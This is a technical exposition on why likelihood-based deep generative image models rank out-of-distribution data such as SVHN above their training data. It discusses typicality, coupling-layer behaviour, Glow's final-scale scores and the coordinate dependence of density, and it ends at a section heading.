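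Information theorists call the region that holds nearly all of the draws the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use Shannon's definition, by which a sequence of N draws is typical if its average code length is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε

For a single draw from a d-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation s, this simplifies to ½ |d − ‖x‖²/s²| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The typical set is a thin shell of radius s√d that does not contain the centre. Their example is a Gaussian over images, centred at uniform mid-grey. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it because every sample comes from the shell.

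Trained networks behave similarly. The all-black image had the highest density of all the inputs tested on the FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. Samples from the CIFAR-10 model didn't look like house numbers either. The 2019 paper concludes that a detector should check whether an input lies in the typical set, and proposes a test for this.

But an anomaly can also lie on the shell, as the shifted cluster in the Gaussian example does. Its centre is 48 away from the model's and its radius is 27.7. Since 48² + 27.7² ≈ 55.4², its points are about as far from the model's centre as normal data. Something similar happens in trained flows. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) measured how far transformed images lay from the centre of the Gaussian in a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images lay close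 to 55.4, as the theory predicts, and so did the SVHN images. So in that flow, SVHN's high likelihood is not due to its images lying nearer the peak of the Gaussian.

### The latent and volume terms

In the ordinary Glow, SVHN's advantage came from the volume term, not from the latent term (the density of the transformed image z under the Gaussian). Nalisnick and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to distrust the volume term. Training rewards a large volume term, which pushes the network to make z highly sensitive to small changes in the image. Regularisation methods for other neural networks have long penalised such sensitivity.

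Nalisnick and colleagues also showed how the two terms scale with the number of dimensions, D. If the flow stretches small distances by a factor of at most L, the volume term is at most D log L. To test this, they copied the two coordinates of a toy dataset of interlocking crescents until the data had up to 100 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the volume term rose and the latent term fell. The public code for Glow limits the effect by using scale factors between 0 and 1, so that coupling layers can only shrink space, but they found that this did not remove the reversal.

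In the constant-volume version of Glow, the coupling layers never scale, so only the 1 × 1 convolutions change volume. The volume term is the image's height times its width times the sum of log |det U_k|, where U_k is the weight matrix of the kth convolution. This term is the same for every image, so the higher score that SVHN still gets must come from the latent term.

Whether the advantage appears in the latent term or the volume term depends on the flow. Osada and colleagues simplified some CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, made others more complex by adding noise, and scored them with five flows trained on CIFAR-10. As complexity fell, the images moved towards the centre of the latent space in all five flows, which raised the latent term. The volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary. This fits the entropy argument, which applies to the total likelihood however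 a flow divides it between the two terms.

### A second-order approximation

Nalisnick and colleagues had already tried to predict the sign of the likelihood gap in 2018, using only simple statistics of the images. Choose a point x₀ and approximate the log-density around it by a quadratic:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-density at x₀, and C is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe its curvature. Average this over Q and over P and subtract. The constant cancels, and if both datasets have their mean at x₀, the gradient term vanishes too:

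(average over Q) − (average over P) ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

The matrices Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariances of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so C is negative and data with a smaller variance gets a higher average log-likelihood. In each dimension of the Gaussian example, the curvature is −1 and the difference in variance is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the formula gives 0.375. The formula is exact here because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic.

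For the constant-volume flow, Nalisnick and colleagues calculated the curvature from the convolution weights, after which they needed only the variance of each colour channel. The figures below are sums of the variances at all 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Green | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
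| Blue | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

Putting these into the formula predicts that SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeds CIFAR-10's by

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2v

where v is the variance of the flow's Gaussian and α₁, α₂ and α₃ are numbers computed from the convolution weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the advantage whatever the weights are. This would explain why averaging five networks made no difference, and why SVHN had the higher likelihood from the start of training to the end. Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution whose log-density curves downwards everywhere, such as the logistic, would not change the sign either.

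Nalisnick and colleagues summarize this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The results for the Glow model trained on ImageNet fit the pattern. Of the datasets they compared, ImageNet has the highest variance, and SVHN, which gains the most likelihood, has the lowest.

### Greying the images

The approximation predicts that shrinking the variance of any dataset should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving every pixel value closer to 128, which greys the image, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN went up. No one would call a greyed photograph of a horse more representative of CIFAR-10 than the original. Both show the same horse, so the content cannot explain the higher likelihood.

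Raising the contrast of images can also lower their likelihood. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of SVHN and scored it with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The SVHN likelihoods then coincided with those of CIFAR-10. They could shift likelihoods by changing the contrast for almost every pair of datasets they tried, with VAEs as well as flows.

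Doubling the contrast of SVHN images lowers their likelihood, but it cannot raise their entropy, because no fixed rule for computing new images from old ones can raise the entropy of data made of whole-number pixel values. The fall in likelihood must therefore come from a larger divergence between the SVHN data and the CIFAR-10 model, so entropy cannot be the only factor that affects likelihood. Adding random noise, however, does raise entropy, and Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found that adding a little noise only to SVHN corrects the ranking.

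### Where the approximation breaks down

Nalisnick and colleagues call their expansion crude, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. One is that the two datasets have equal means. They checked this and found that SVHN's average pixel values all fall within CIFAR-10's range, but at some positions the two averages differ by almost 38 grey levels out of 256. That is 0.6 standard deviations for CIFAR-10's red values, which have a standard deviation of about 63 levels. If the model were a Gaussian with independent pixels, a shift of that size would lower the average log-likelihood by 0.18 nats per dimension, while SVHN's smaller variance would raise it by only about 0.09. Most positions differ by less than the maximum, so the effect of the variance may still outweigh that of the shift, but the difference in means is too large to ignore.

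The quadratic approximation is also reliable only near x₀, which here is the average image. This matters because, as the typical set shows, almost all images in 3,072 dimensions can be far from the average. The approximation holds at any distance for a Gaussian, but it may not for a neural network.

The simple form of the result covers only constant-volume flows. It does not apply to the ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies, or to PixelCNNs and VAEs, though all of these show the same reversal. Even for the constant-volume flow, the derivation treats the shifts in the coupling layers as constants, when in the real network each shift is the output of a neural network and changes with the image. Osada and colleagues object more generally that the analysis assumes the latent and volume terms are consistent from one dataset to another, whereas both differ considerably in their measurements.

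The formula's most serious weakness is that it uses only the variance of each pixel and ignores how pixels vary together. With independent Gaussian pixels, SVHN gains 0.09 nats (about 0.13 bits) per dimension, roughly an eighth of the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension with the ordinary Glow. The formula also predicts equal likelihoods for the Constant and Noise datasets because their pixels have the same variance, but their actual scores are at opposite extremes.

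The full expression, with complete covariance matrices, does not have this defect. For example, suppose a Gaussian model gives two neighbouring pixels a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. Under this model, the sum of the two pixels varies a lot and their difference varies little, so the log-density drops steeply when the pixels differ. Smoother data, in which each pixel still has variance 1 but the correlation is 0.99, scores 0.43 nats higher on average than data from the model. The smoother data has 1.13 nats less entropy, which outweighs its divergence of 0.70 nats from the model.

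## What image models learn: pixel patterns shared by all images

The example of the two correlated pixels shows that a model that has learned only how similar neighbouring pixels are can give smoother data a higher likelihood than its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues examined trained flows, mainly RealNVP, to find out how much more these models learn. RealNVP's AUROC on SVHN was 0.060 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.063 after training on CelebA.

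### How a coupling layer gains likelihood

A coupling layer replaces the masked pixel values b with (b + t) · exp(s), where t and s depend only on the visible pixels. Training favors large values of s because their sum is the volume term. But a large s also magnifies b + t, and the Gaussian density is low for outputs far from zero. A large s therefore increases the likelihood only when b + t is close to zero, which requires −t to predict the masked pixels accurately.

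We can work out what this accuracy is worth. Suppose the predictions miss b by σ (root mean square) and no later layer changes the value. Its average contribution to the log-likelihood, in nats, is

s − ½ σ² exp(2s) − 0.919

This is highest when exp(s) = 1/σ, where it equals −ln σ − 1.419. Halving the prediction error adds ln 2 nats, or one bit, per masked value. SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension would match errors on house numbers slightly less than half those on CIFAR-10 images. This estimate is rough because a real flow passes each value through many layers.

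The network has to compute s from the visible pixels alone. A large s is safe where the surroundings are uniform, since a pixel surrounded by black pixels is almost always black, whatever the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scales were largest in backgrounds and in large patches of one colour. Simple images consist mostly of such regions, so they gain the most likelihood. The gain stays finite because dequantisation adds noise that no network can predict, so the error cannot fall below the noise's standard deviation of about 0.29 grey levels.

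PNG compression works in a similar way. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that PNG predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left and encodes only the difference. This similarity would help explain why ranking by PNG file size matches so much of the models' ranking.

### What the layers predict

RealNVP normally uses a checkerboard mask, in which masked and visible pixels alternate. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two such layers on FashionMNIST and plotted the predictions −t as images. The predictions matched the masked pixels well for clothing and for MNIST digits, which the network had never seen. The first layers of a larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet predicted the pixels of CelebA faces just as well.

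RealNVP and Glow also use channel-wise masks. The flow first splits the image into several smaller images, each holding a different subset of the pixels, and then masks some of these smaller images. The masked pixels again have visible neighbours in the original image, so the network can predict them from those neighbours.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried a horizontal mask, which prevents a layer from predicting most pixels from their immediate neighbours. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image based on the top half, the next layer changes the top half based on the bottom half, and later layers keep alternating. In a three-layer flow trained on FashionMNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as expected. But the second and third layers reconstructed their masked halves almost perfectly, even for images of digits, which the flow was not trained on.

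A network trained only on clothing cannot predict the top half of a digit from the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the result to co-adaptation between layers, in which the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer decodes it. They suspect the same happens with the standard masks, where it is harder to see.

They also viewed the flow's final output, the latent vector z, as an image. It looks like noise, but the edges of an MNIST digit are visible in it and become clear after averaging over 40 draws of the dequantisation noise. They take this as evidence that the flow encodes how an image looks rather than what it depicts.

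The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that these pictures don't prove that much, because z could show edges and also encode the object, perhaps spread over the whole vector where no one would see it. The clearest visualisations also cover only the first two or three layers, while later layers seem to perform more complex operations over longer distances. Image classifiers also detect edges in their first layers and can still recognise objects.

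An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the reviewer. They encoded images with a RealNVP trained on CelebA faces, replaced the part of the latent code z for a central 10 by 10 square with random draws, and decoded the result. The surroundings stayed almost unchanged and a face appeared in the square, even in house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. So the flow must have learned something about faces, although what it learned has little effect on the likelihood.

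### Why the training objective leaves this open

Maximum likelihood depends only on the density at the training points. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that this puts almost no constraint on the density at the anomalies. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of anomalies, there is another density with the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at every anomaly.

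A density can be altered to favor anomalies without changing the likelihood of the training images. Suppose we draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half of the probability. We keep the density inside them as it is and move all the remaining probability into tiny balls around the anomalies. The smaller these balls are, the higher the density in them. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the objective does not favor either. We would not expect a network to learn the altered density, so something other than the objective must determine which density it learns. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the preferences built into the architecture and the training procedure.

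Normalizing flows miss these anomalies even though they have the capacity to detect them. A RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in the pair was assigned the higher likelihood. This training did not generalize to other anomalies. A flow trained to reject CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and a flow trained to reject SVHN did the same for CelebA.

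### Different masks, narrower networks and extracted features

If the flow gains likelihood by predicting pixels from their neighbours, making that prediction harder should improve anomaly detection. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in RealNVPs of the same size, with eight coupling layers. The third, a new cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants and changes each quadrant based on the previous one. Information about a quadrant has to pass through four layers before it can help predict that quadrant, which makes it harder for the layers to co-adapt.

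| Mask | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Anomalies score higher | Anomalies score higher |
| Horizontal | Anomalies score higher on average, but by less | Anomalies score higher on average, but by less |
| Cycle-mask | Normal data scores higher on average | Anomalies still score slightly higher |

They also narrowed the networks that compute s and t by inserting a layer in the middle of each that squeezes the signal into l numbers and another that expands it again. With a small l, the network can no longer copy its input to its output. On FashionMNIST, the clothing scored higher than the digits at l = 100, with considerable overlap. At l = 50 and 10, it scored much higher, because the likelihood of the digits fell as l shrank while that of the clothing stayed the same. At l = 10, the flow could no longer predict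 the pixels of a digit accurately, and some of its predictions for digits looked like clothes.

On CelebA, with l = 150, 80 and 30, the ranking also improved, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than the faces. Kirichenko and colleagues concede that their changes do not completely solve the problem. A bottleneck alone isn't enough in other models either. A VAE, which another reviewer noted has a bottleneck by design, shows the same reversal.

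Kirichenko and colleagues got better results when they trained RealNVP on features instead of pixels. They used 1,792 features extracted from each image by EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.063 to above 0.999 for the flow trained on CelebA and from 0.060 to 0.733 for the one trained on CIFAR-10. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. But EfficientNet had already learned to recognise objects from labelled images, which the flow could not do.

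### Models trained on different images rank images alike

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* by comparing likelihoods from models trained on different data. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small photographs. They compared the models' likelihoods using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the images by likelihood in the same order. Every pair of models had a correlation above 0.96, so a Glow trained only on house numbers ranks images almost exactly as one trained on animals and vehicles does. For models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST, the correlation was 0.85.

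Very simple local statistics give much the same ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far each pixel differs from the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. In every dataset these differences cluster around zero, most tightly in SVHN. They used a histogram to estimate how common each difference is, then added up the log-probabilities over the image. This score correlated above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Small Glow models that treat an image as sixteen unrelated patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and so cannot represent a whole object such as a horse, correlated above 0.95 with the full models.

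They also separated an image's texture from its content using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). An image made from the amplitudes of one image and the phases of another looks like the one that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. The amplitudes determine how strongly pixels correlate at each distance, so a Gaussian model that captured only those correlations would give roughly the same result.

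Some of this agreement is guaranteed, as it was with PNG, so the number of bits that local patterns account for matters more. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) measured this in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* by comparing the full PixelCNN model with a local version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The figures are in bits per dimension (KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters).

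| Trained on | Images scored | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

A model that uses the whole image needs 0.13 fewer bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 than the local model, or about 400 fewer bits per image, but no fewer on SVHN. The structure it learns beyond three pixels therefore does favour the normal data, CIFAR-10. But the local model needs about 3,440 fewer bits for an SVHN image than for a CIFAR-10 image, and 400 bits reduce that gap by only an eighth. Samples from the local model have plausible textures but no recognisable content.

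Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh also varied the distance on FashionMNIST from one pixel to five. As the distance increased, the code length for clothing fell from 3.17 to 2.88 bits per dimension. The code length for digits was shortest at a distance of two, at 1.48, then rose slightly to 1.51 at five. This suggests that the longer-range patterns are specific to clothing.

### The final scale of Glow

Glow processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two, it sends half of the values directly to the latent vector and passes the rest on, so that the final scale works on a grid of only 4 by 4 positions with 48 channels each. The log-likelihood is then a sum of three contributions:

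log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

Each contribution is the Gaussian log-density of the values leaving that scale plus the log of the volume change within it. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the first two contributions dominate the total and rank images similarly under models trained on different datasets. The final contribution, c₃, does not rank them similarly, with an average correlation between models of only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

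The final scale also determines what the image shows. In one test, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image were encoded with the same Glow, and their final-scale values were swapped before decoding. The object in each decoded image came from whichever image had supplied those values. In another test, the final-scale values were kept fixed while the others were adjusted to maximize the likelihood. The object kept its overall shape, but the fine detail blurred away.

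So they used only the c₃ part of the likelihood as the score. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. LSUN is a large collection of photographs of scenes and objects.

| Score | Latent values used | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 3,072 | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| First scale | 1,536 | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.703 |
| Second scale | 768 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.565 |
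| Final scale | 768 | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |

On SVHN, this nearly matches the 0.939 that they reached by comparing the likelihood with that of a second model. Anyone with a trained Glow can compute c₃ without further training. However, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the Glow in these tests on Tiny Images before adapting it to CIFAR-10, so the results may not fully carry over to a model trained only on the normal data.

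The final scale does less well on harder anomalies. Detection of CIFAR-100 images, which have much the same texture as CIFAR-10 images, remains close to chance. In a test on brain scans, where the anomalies came from a different type of MRI, the AUROC rose only from 0.533 to 0.592. Schirrmeister and colleagues had not expected a larger gain, because these anomalies do not differ in the type of object.

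### How much depends on the architecture

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the role of architecture directly by changing it and keeping the data the same. They replaced Glow's convolutions, which apply the same small filter everywhere in the image, with fully connected layers, whose structure does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. This network fit FashionMNIST much worse than the ordinary Glow, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9, but it was much better at detecting MNIST images as anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.15. The likelihoods from fully connected models trained on the two datasets had a correlation of −0.2, so images that were likely under one model no longer tended to be likely under the other.

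The entropies of clothing and digits were the same in both cases, so only the divergences can have changed. An AUROC of 0.81 means that most digits now take more bits to encode than most pieces of clothing, so they probably average more than 4.8 bits per dimension. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on MNIST encodes digits at 1.262 bits per dimension, which puts the divergence at about 3.5 or more, compared with 0.571 for their convolutional model of FashionMNIST. Unlike the fully connected network, the convolutional one can encode digits in few bits without having been trained on any, which is why it gives them a high likelihood.

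This experiment shows that the reversal depends on the architecture, but other differences between the models complicate the comparison. The fully connected Glow also had only 8 steps per scale instead of 32, and some of its layers kept their random starting weights. It also models clothing poorly, using about 1,500 more bits per image. Its detection improves because its density fits worse, so the result gives little support for using better density models to detect anomalies.

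Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation either, because models without them fail too. An autoregressive model tested in *Autoregressive Models* (2019) needed only 0.008 bits per dimension for an all-black image and 0.16 for an all-white one. Havtorn and colleagues found that low-level features also dominate the likelihood of VAEs, according to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023). Kirichenko and colleagues state in their abstract that they analysed one type of flow. They expect many of their conclusions to extend to other types, but *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes continuous flows, which replace the stack of layers with a differential equation, as understudied for out-of-distribution detection.

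These very different networks all predict pixels well from nearby pixels. This makes the divergence small for any natural image, so the difference in entropy determines which dataset gets the higher likelihood. For example, the Glow that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on Tiny Images used 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 3.40 of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 itself. For SVHN, it used 2.34, against 2.07 for a Glow trained on SVHN. The house numbers in SVHN thus took 1.07 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images under a model not trained specifically on either dataset. The gap was 1.075 for the Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, so training specifically on CIFAR-10 appears to have barely changed it.

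The reviewer of Kirichenko and colleagues who doubted the visualisations made a similar point about size. The reviewer put the content of an image at perhaps 20 bits and its pixel values at 20,000, so that even a tiny difference in texture outweighs the content. These figures are illustrative, and the 400 bits that PixelCNN gains from longer-range structure suggest that the content may amount to more than 20 bits, though not all of that structure need concern objects. But the final-scale score supports the argument. The same network, with the same weights, goes from 0.088 to 0.929 on SVHN when the score leaves out the earlier scales, so the network must already contain information that separates the datasets.

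Kim and Yoon corrected the ranking without changing the network by adding noise to SVHN. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. The entropy argument predicts this result, but so does Kirichenko and colleagues' account, because a coupling layer cannot predict random noise from the neighbouring pixels and has to use a smaller scale. In another version, Kim and Yoon gave the flow only noise, and made it stronger for inputs that a separate, pretrained network rated less similar to the training images. Detection worked about as well as when they added the noise to the image. Since the flow received no image, the pretrained network must have supplied all the information about content, and the likelihood reflected only the strength of the noise.

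## Whether the model is wrong or density is the wrong score

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher density than photographs of horses. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 images may do the same, in which case density is the wrong score and better training cannot help. If only the model does this, Bishop's rule is sound and the networks estimate density badly. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to the networks.

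### The argument for estimation error

The support of a distribution is the set of points where its density is above zero. Zhang and colleagues would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many draws, so they assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap. The true CIFAR-10 density is then zero at every house number and positive at every CIFAR-10 photograph, so an exact model would separate the two with an AUROC of 1. Real models have far lower AUROCs, so on this view they wrongly assign positive density to house numbers.

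Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly concede the point. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, the divergence between them is infinite, as mentioned earlier, and an exact model of CIFAR-10 would assign SVHN zero likelihood. Trained models instead assign SVHN rather high likelihoods, which they take as a sign that poor fit may be part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test the assumption of separate supports. They defend it by arguing that overlap would have implausible consequences. One is that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, because some images could have come from either. But the unavoidable error can be negligible, which weakens this objection to overlap. The two Gaussians in the earlier worked example overlap everywhere, yet a detector that measured distance from the centre would practically never confuse a draw at 55.4 with one at 27.7.

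Overlap also means that a wrong model can detect anomalies better than an exact one. Suppose the normal data have density p(x) and the anomalies have a density q(x) that is positive everywhere. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by p(x)/q(x) is optimal, so a model whose density is proportional to that ratio would detect anomalies better than a model that matches p(x) exactly.

To show this with networks, Zhang and colleagues needed a true density they could compute, so they treated the distribution of a published Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true one. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for only 50 epochs. The second model fit worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples against 3.45 for the true model. But it was slightly better at detecting CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors increased the bits per dimension more for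 the faces than for the new samples.

This result is odd, but it is weak evidence against overlap. The fully connected Glow of Schirrmeister and colleagues also fit its training data worse and detected anomalies better, on real clothing and real digits. When supports are separate, no model can detect anomalies better than an exact one, but a bad model can still do better than a good one.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the typical set is the right definition of normal data. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the single most likely sequence is 100 heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence that has exactly 75 heads with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and increases its total probability, since 100 heads is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as likely as the sequence it replaces. If we use the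 typical set because it is small and holds nearly all the probability, the new set is at least as good, and it would count 100 heads as normal.

### How little misplaced probability is enough

Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to explain why a model that wrongly gives house numbers a high density never generates one. Suppose the normal data consists of a million equally likely images, and the anomalies are 100 other images. If a model moves 0.0001 of the total probability to the anomalies, each anomaly gets a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than any normal image now has. Yet the model generates an anomaly only once in 10,000 draws on average, and the average code length of normal data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats.

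The published figures for SVHN allow a similar calculation, in which the misplaced probability is far smaller. The divergence estimated earlier means that an average house number costs about 1,020 bits more under the CIFAR-10 model of Nalisnick and colleagues than under their SVHN model. Now imagine a model that mixes two densities:

p(x) = (1 − w) · p_photo(x) + w · p_house(x)

Here p_photo is a model of CIFAR-10 that gives house numbers no density, p_house is the model trained on SVHN, and w is the share of probability reserved for house numbers. Encoding a house-number image takes −log₂ w more bits under the mixture than under p_house. With w = 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, the difference is 1,020 bits, so the mixture reproduces the measured average of 2.389 bits per dimension.

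This reserve adds about 1.44 × 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ bits for each CIFAR-10 image, or about 10⁻³⁰² bits over all 50,000 training images. Double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 − w from 1, so training would provide no signal to remove the reserve. The mixture would generate a house number about once in 10³⁰⁷ draws.

Reserving much less probability for house numbers would still spoil detection. At w = 2⁻⁴³²², the average house-number image would have a negative log-likelihood of 3.464 bits per dimension, the same as the average CIFAR-10 test image. A model of this form would have to keep the total probability of house numbers below 2⁻⁴³²² to rank them correctly even on average.

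This arithmetic is only illustrative. It assumes the SVHN model is the exact distribution of house numbers, and nobody has shown that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 contains such a component. But it shows that the error may not be visible in samples or in the likelihood of test data.

It also suggests why simple anomalies benefit most. The fewer images a group contains, the less total probability a model needs to give each one a high probability. There are 2²⁴ possible single-colour images at any given size, but 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible 32 by 32 pixel images in all. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that smooth images such as SVHN's take up much less of image space than textured ones, but note that this is hard to establish for real datasets.

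Maximum likelihood also penalizes a model infinitely for giving a training image zero density, but only negligibly for placing 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability elsewhere. Models therefore tend to spread their probability too widely, and the architecture influences where the excess goes. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ with an added objective that lowered the likelihood of known anomalies, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with a flow, and found that this did not lower the model's likelihood on normal data. So equally good models without the error exist, but ordinary training does not seem to find them.

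### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

Le Lan and Dinh argue that ranking by density would be unreliable even with a perfect model. An image file is one way to record a scene, and an invertible transformation of the file keeps all its information. They therefore propose that, given unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity, a detector should flag the same objects whichever invertible representation it uses. Density thresholds break this principle because density is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates can change those volumes.

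A one-dimensional example shows how much the density can change with the quantity recorded. Suppose a factory makes square rods whose width x is between 0 and 1 centimetre. The density of x is 2x, so wide rods are more common than narrow ones. An inspector could record the width, the cross-sectional area x², or the fourth power x⁴, which is proportional to the rod's stiffness. Each of these numbers determines the others. Dividing 2x by the derivative of the new quantity with respect to x gives the new density, which is 2x/(2x) = 1 for the area and 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²) for the fourth power.

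| Quantity recorded | Density at the rod of width 0.1 | Density at the rod of width 0.9 | The 5% of rods with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | Narrower than 0.22 |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 | Undefined, as all densities are equal |
| Fourth power, x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | Wider than 0.97 |

The inspector knows the exact density in all three cases. An inspector who records width rejects the thinnest rods, one who records stiffness rejects the thickest, and one who records area has no grounds to reject any. Each group of rods has the same probability in every case, and only the density differs.

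Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with any continuous, positive density on a convex region. For almost any score assigned to the points, an invertible change of coordinates that alters only one coordinate can make the density equal that score. The problem can occur even when the overall distribution is fixed, for example as a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, a rotation that fades out with distance can swap a chosen normal point with a chosen anomaly, which exchanges their densities but leaves the distribution unchanged. A flow that maps images to a Gaussian is therefore not guaranteed to give anomalies lower density just because the distribution is Gaussian.

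They also built an example from coloured pixels. Almost all are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, within a cube 1 unit wide, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black cube has a thousand times the volume of the white one, so black and white have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey.

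Dividing by a reference density removes the dependence on coordinates. If the inspector divides the density of the rods by a second density, such as one uniform in width, the ratio is 2x regardless of which quantity is recorded, because the conversion factor appears in both densities and cancels. An anomaly is then a rod that is rare compared with the reference. Le Lan and Dinh stress that choosing the reference means guessing how anomalies are distributed, as Bishop's rule does implicitly with its uniform density.

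The theorem shows that some coordinates give a bad ranking, but not that pixel values are such coordinates, so it leaves open how much of the observed failure the choice of coordinates explains. PixelCNN++ also assigns probabilities rather than densities to images with whole-number pixel values. Relabelling the images cannot change these probabilities, yet the model wrongly ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, as badly as Glow does. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but reply that discrete data still involves an arbitrary choice of which inputs count as the same outcome.

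Zhang and colleagues object that a density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates. If house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, no such change can rank them above photographs. In response, Le Lan and Dinh question whether the supports are separate, since adding any Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere.

This reply is correct but does not explain the size of the measured likelihoods. Suppose, for illustration, that a house number differs from the closest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 20 grey levels per value, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 grey level. The density at the house number is then lower than at that photograph by 20²/2 = 200 nats per value, or about 289 bits. But the entire measured negative log-likelihood is only 2.389 bits per value. If the true density there is similar, the distributions must overlap far more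 than slight noise would cause.

### Thin regions with high density and little probability

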